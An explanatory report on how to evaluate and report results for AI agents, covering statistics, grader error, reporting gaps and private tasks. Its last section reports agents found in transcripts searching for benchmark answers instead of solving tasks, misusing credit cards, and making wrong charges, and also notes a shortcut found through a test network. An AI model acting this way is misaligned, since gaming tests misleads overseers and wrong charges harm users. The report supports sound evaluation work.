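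The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) drew two lessons from an exercise in testing agents: assess an agent's steps as carefully as its final outcome, and test a model grader's instructions on hard cases and revise them before relying on its grades. In separate work, AISI found that raising the usual caps on computing power changes agents' measured capability and how fast the best agents seem to improve. Evaluations should therefore report the computing budget alongside each score.

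*How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026), a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, includes a six-item checklist to use before publishing an evaluation. It also rebuilds one public task step by step. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), the agent has to fit curves to the peaks in a spectrum of graphene and report a ratio that indicates defects in the material. A script that only read off the heights of the peaks, without fitting anything, got the ratio right on all eight tasks. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given the script full marks, so the guide adds checks on the fitted values for each peak.

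*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), says evaluators should disclose their relationship with the system's developer. When the authors built the suite themselves, the conflict of interest is already obvious, so readers would learn more from a sentence on how many versions of the agent the authors tried.

### Where the rules conflict

NIST's draft presents the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but researchers at Princeton University want repeated runs to be a basic requirement and use five runs per task themselves. How many runs are needed depends on the claim, since extra runs help most when the claim is about the suite's own tasks or about whether an agent works every time.

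Recommendations on publishing tasks also conflict. Zhu and colleagues encourage developers to publish theirs, while ISED argues that only withholding a large proportion of tasks can substantially reduce contamination.

The advice on held-out tasks works poorly for small suites. The International Network suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final score. On a suite of 40, that leaves 8 to 12 tasks for the final score, and a pass rate of 60% on 10 tasks has a standard error of 15 percentage points. The network calls these shares a rule of thumb, but no split of 40 tasks leaves enough for both tuning and the final score. A small team would do better to tune on all 40 and ask someone else to write the tasks for the final score.

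### How often people follow the rules

None of the ten agent benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed met every reporting item on their checklist, and eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design or implementation. These benchmarks are popular and were chosen partly because leading AI companies use them, so less popular suites are unlikely to do better.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined public records of about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, most of which are probably not agent benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the records lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt template. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for.

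When a developer and a third party had both reported the same result, developers gave 0.0% of the settings and third parties gave 16.6%. Both figures may be somewhat low, because Reuel and colleagues took the data from existing databases, which can omit details that a paper includes.

Outside checks were also rare: 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases, which is a good reason to want a second measurement.

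### What each claim needs

The evidence a result needs depends on which errors could make the claim false. The table gives rough minimums for four common claims. Its task counts for comparisons come from the earlier power calculations, which use a baseline pass rate of 70%.

| | This change helped our agent | A beats B on this suite | A is better at this kind of work | A succeeds X% of the time in use |
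|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Past failures, plus things the agent already does well | Any, if the authors describe it | A random draw or written rule for a defined kind of work | A random draw from real requests, or weights to match them |
| Tasks and runs | 20 to 50 tasks for a gain of 20 points or more, one run per version | The suite as it is, three to five runs per task | About 165 tasks for a 10-point lead and 680 for 5 points, one run each | About 200 tasks for ±5 points if X is near 85%, one run each |
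| Interval and test | Paired count of tasks gained and lost | Interval from the repeated runs | Paired test and an interval that allow for task sampling and related tasks | Interval that allows for task sampling and grader error |
| Grader error | Read every task whose verdict changed | Measure it separately for A and B | Measure it separately for A and B | Measure both kinds and correct X |
| Held-out tasks | A few, once the team has tried many changes | None, but disclose any tuning on the suite | All the scored tasks | All, from requests made after development ended |
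| Scaffolds and baselines | The old version, rerun under the same limits | Full settings, with equal care for B | The same, plus a simple baseline, and several scaffolds if the claim is about models | The scaffold and limits that users will have |
| Task-level results | For the team's own use | Every run of every task | Every run, with related tasks marked | Results for each kind of request |

A team testing a change to its own agent needs the least information before trusting a result, because it can undo the change if later results are worse. If the new version passes eight tasks that the old one failed, and fails one that the old one passed, the exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.04. The team then needs to read only those nine pairs of transcripts, which should show whether the change caused the improvement. If the tasks were chosen from the old version's past failures, the team has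 to rerun the old version too.

For the claim that A beats B on a particular suite, the only statistical error is run-to-run variation, which had a variance of 0.04 for one agent measured earlier and 0.11 for another. With a value of 0.08 for both A and B, and five runs on each of 50 tasks, the standard error of the lead is

√(2 × 0.08 / 250) = 2.5 points.

A suite of 50 tasks can establish a lead of about 5 points on those tasks. Grader error is often a bigger threat to this claim. Suppose agents A and B both succeed on 70% of runs, but the grader accepts 95% of A's correct work and 85% of B's. Even if the grader never accepts bad work, A will score 66.5% and B 59.5%.

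The report should also state the agent's settings, including its scaffold, time limit and tools. PyTorchKR cites an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in which moving OpenAI models from the Codex scaffold to one called Terminus-2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. The gap shrank when the agents had more time, so the auditors attributed it to the time limit more than to ability. A reader who knew the scaffold but not the time limit would draw the wrong conclusion. Wiedmann and colleagues found that telling an agent to verify its answer had little effect on how it checked its work, but giving it a dedicated verification tool changed this substantially.

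The choice of tasks, their small number, and any tuning all affect whether a result supports the claim that agent A is better at a kind of work. A comparison of two finished products can test each in its own scaffold, but a claim about the underlying models requires testing them in more than one scaffold.

Estimating how often an agent will succeed in actual use doesn't require comparing it with another agent, but it places the strictest requirement on how tasks are chosen. Two hundred requests drawn at random from last month's records would give a better estimate than 2,000 invented ones. The success rate should also be reported with a description of the failures. Researchers at Princeton University point out that an agent might fail by returning its answer in the wrong format or by deleting a production database, and a pass rate counts these equally. They argue that 90% accuracy may be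 suitable when a person checks the work but inadequate when the agent acts alone.

### Appraising an invented paper

Suppose a paper introduces a new agent for office work. Its authors wrote 40 tasks, ran the agent and a baseline once on each, and scored the results by exact match. The agent passed 34 tasks (85%) and the baseline passed 26 (65%). The paper concludes that the agent is better at office work than the baseline and succeeds 85% of the time.

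If we treat the tasks as a random sample for now, the 95% Wilson intervals are 71% to 93% for the agent and 50% to 78% for the baseline. These intervals overlap, but a paired comparison can still find a clear difference when agents attempt the same tasks. Overlap is therefore a poor rule for such agents, though readers often take it to mean there is no evidence of a difference. ISED uses overlap this way in an example with two models that score 83 and 87 out of 100.

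The paper doesn't contain enough information for a paired test. The totals show that the agent solved eight more tasks than the baseline, but not how many tasks the baseline solved and the agent failed. Since the agent failed six tasks altogether, that number could be anything from zero to six. The exact test gives a different answer in each case:

| Tasks only the baseline solved | Tasks only the agent solved | p-value |
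|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 13 | 0.096 |
| 6 | 14 | 0.115 |

The same 34 and 26 passes could therefore be strong evidence of a difference or fairly weak evidence. If the two agents' results were unrelated, the expected number of tasks that only the baseline solved would be 40 × 0.15 × 0.65, or about four. Agents tend to fail the same tasks, so the true number is probably lower, and the result may well be significant. Authors already have this number in their per-task results and should report it so that readers don't have to guess.

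An unpaired calculation from the totals gives the 20-point lead a standard error of 9.4 points and a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 38.5 points. An exact unpaired test, which is safer with so few tasks, gives a p-value of 0.07.

There is fairly good evidence that the agent's lead over the baseline on just these 40 tasks is not due to chance. If all the variation came from run-to-run luck, the standard error would still be 9.4 points. With the run-to-run variances measured earlier, 0.04 and 0.11, it would be 4.5 or 7.4 points, which would make the lead 4.5 or 2.7 standard errors. If the baseline is the previous version of the agent, the authors have good reason to keep the new one.

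The difference between the two agents could still come from the grader. The authors wrote the stored answers and probably made sure their agent uses the same format. If 8 of the baseline's 14 failures were correct answers in another format, counting them as passes would give both agents 34.

The claim about office work in general is much weaker. If the authors tried ten versions of the agent on these tasks and reported the best, that alone could have raised its score by roughly 6 to 9 points. In the earlier example, where the author's tasks suited the agent's tools, the choice of tasks put two equally good agents 12 points apart. Errors of those sizes would add up to about the whole 20-point lead, and nothing in the paper shows whether either one occurred.

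An 85% success rate on the 40 tasks doesn't show that the agent would succeed 85% of the time in use, because nobody knows how the tasks compare with what users would ask for. The interval of 71% to 93% also understates the uncertainty, since it assumes random sampling and a perfect grader.

### The cheapest improvements

Authors could report some of the missing facts at no cost. The table lists the missing facts from cheapest to most expensive. Its run costs use the median prices given earlier for airline tasks (44 cents) and software repair ($3.26).

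| Added fact | Cost | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail for each task and agent | None | The p-value, anywhere from 0.008 to 0.115 |
| Number of versions tried, and any tuning on these tasks | One or two sentences | How much of the score is selection or tuning |
| A person's verdict on all 80 outputs | About 13 hours, at ten minutes each | The size of the lead, or who leads |
| The agent's model in a simple scaffold | 40 runs, or $18 to $130 | Whether the new design explains the lead |
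| Two more runs of each task by both agents | 160 runs, or $70 to $520 | Run-to-run error, which falls by about 40% |
| 40 new tasks from an outsider | About 120 hours, at three hours each | Whether the lead carries over to other tasks |

Checking the results by hand is probably the best use of money. The check has to cover passes as well as failures, and the reviewer shouldn't know which agent produced which output. More runs are less urgent here because the lead is large compared with plausible run-to-run variation.

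New tasks written by an outsider are expensive, but no other item on the list directly tests the paper's main claim. If the baseline solved two of the original tasks that the new agent failed, the paired standard error on 40 new tasks of the same kind would be about 8 points, and a true lead of 20 points would usually be detectable. With 20 new tasks, the standard error would be 11 points, and a disappointing result would be hard to interpret.

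Suppose the authors add the first three items, which show that the baseline solved one task the agent failed, that they finished the agent before writing the suite, and that the hand check changes two verdicts without affecting the agent's lead. The paper would then show convincingly that the agent beats this baseline on these tasks, and it would be reasonable evidence about similar tasks. The authors would still need to drop the claim about success in use.

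### Whether reporting rules price out small groups

A university team can't pay for hundreds of expert-written tasks, and sometimes can't afford even the model fees. At the software-repair price, running 680 tasks with two agents costs about $4,400. If only large companies can follow the rules, small groups may stop publishing, or their work may get less attention than a company's own announcements.

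Existing guidance doesn't fully resolve this objection. The International Network says it is still unclear which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritize. Reuel and colleagues argue that checklists take a lot of attention, make teams repeat work, and have not been widely adopted. Their system fills in most fields automatically from existing records, and a partly completed record is still useful.

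Most of the rules take little work. In an afternoon, a team could publish its 40 rows of results, name the scaffold and time limit, and say how many versions it tried. *Preregistration*, writing down the planned experiments before running them, takes little more effort and makes it harder to choose a favourable comparison afterwards. The more demanding rules apply only to broad claims or small differences, so a team with 40 tasks can avoid them by claiming less.

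The objection is right that small groups working alone mostly can't establish small differences between agents on a broad kind of work. Relaxing the standard wouldn't help, because 40 tasks would still not show which agent is better. These groups could instead share the work of writing tasks with others, or run their agent on a standard benchmark that has published task-level results for rival agents, provided they use the benchmark's scaffold and limits.

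### When the tasks have to stay private

Evaluators may have to keep tasks private because the tasks contain customer data or dangerous information, or because publishing them would let future models train on the answers. In such cases, ISED recommends that evaluators share how they built and validated the dataset, descriptive data about it, and possibly some synthetic examples. They can also give more detail to trusted bodies than to the public.

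None of these reasons prevents authors from publishing verdicts. A file listing whether the agent and the baseline passed each task gives readers all they need for a paired test without revealing the tasks' contents. If the authors also mark which tasks share a source, readers can account for related tasks. The Hugging Face guide likewise treats the task, the environment, the grader, the transcripts and the results as separate parts, and has authors decide what to publish for each.

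Someone outside the team has to see the tasks, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, because verdicts alone don't show whether the tasks are fair or the grader is right. An outside organisation can also keep the tasks and run the tests. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen. The programme begins with models that process both images and text, so it doesn't yet help most agent developers.

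Hosted testing may make this easier. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes running six open models on a private engineering benchmark from Google, entirely on Hugging Face's machines. A similar service could let a rival's agent attempt private tasks without giving the rival a copy of them. The agent would still see the tasks, so the host would need to control its internet access and keep the transcripts.

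### Reading transcripts and doing the statistics

Some evaluators would rather spend time reading transcripts than calculating intervals, and they have good evidence that reading finds serious faults that final scores would not reveal. When Kapoor and colleagues used language models to help inspect their leaderboard's logs, they found agents that searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, and others that misused credit cards while booking flights. Researchers at Princeton University found from transcripts that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation on τ-bench across all the models they tested.

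Zhu and colleagues also found large faults in CVE-Bench, in which agents attack vulnerable web applications. One check counted an attack as a success if a delay command appeared in the database log, even if the command had never run. Agents passed another type of attack so consistently in trial runs that the researchers suspected a bug, and they found a shortcut through the test network. Using the checklist to repair the suite reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points.

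Transcripts can explain a low score too. In the Hugging Face example, the model gpt-oss-120b attempted eight tasks three times each and failed 13 of the 24 runs. PyTorchKR reports that 11 of those failures had no results file and two had a wrong fit. The pass rate was 46% across all runs, but 85% among the 13 that produced a file. A developer who saw only the first number might try to improve the model's curve fitting, when the main problem was missing files.

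But reading transcripts can't show whether the invented paper's lead of 34 to 26 would hold on another set of tasks, because the lead could be luck even if every transcript were flawless. Conclusions from reading also depend on how many transcripts are read. If a reviewer reads 20 randomly chosen passes and finds no cheating, the true rate of cheating among passes could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

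On a suite of 40 tasks, evaluators can both read the transcripts and run a paired test. They should read the transcripts first, because a faulty task or grader changes the verdicts that go into the test. For larger suites, the International Network suggests using language models to scan transcripts for cheating and other problems, and comparing a representative sample of the models' findings with human judgements.
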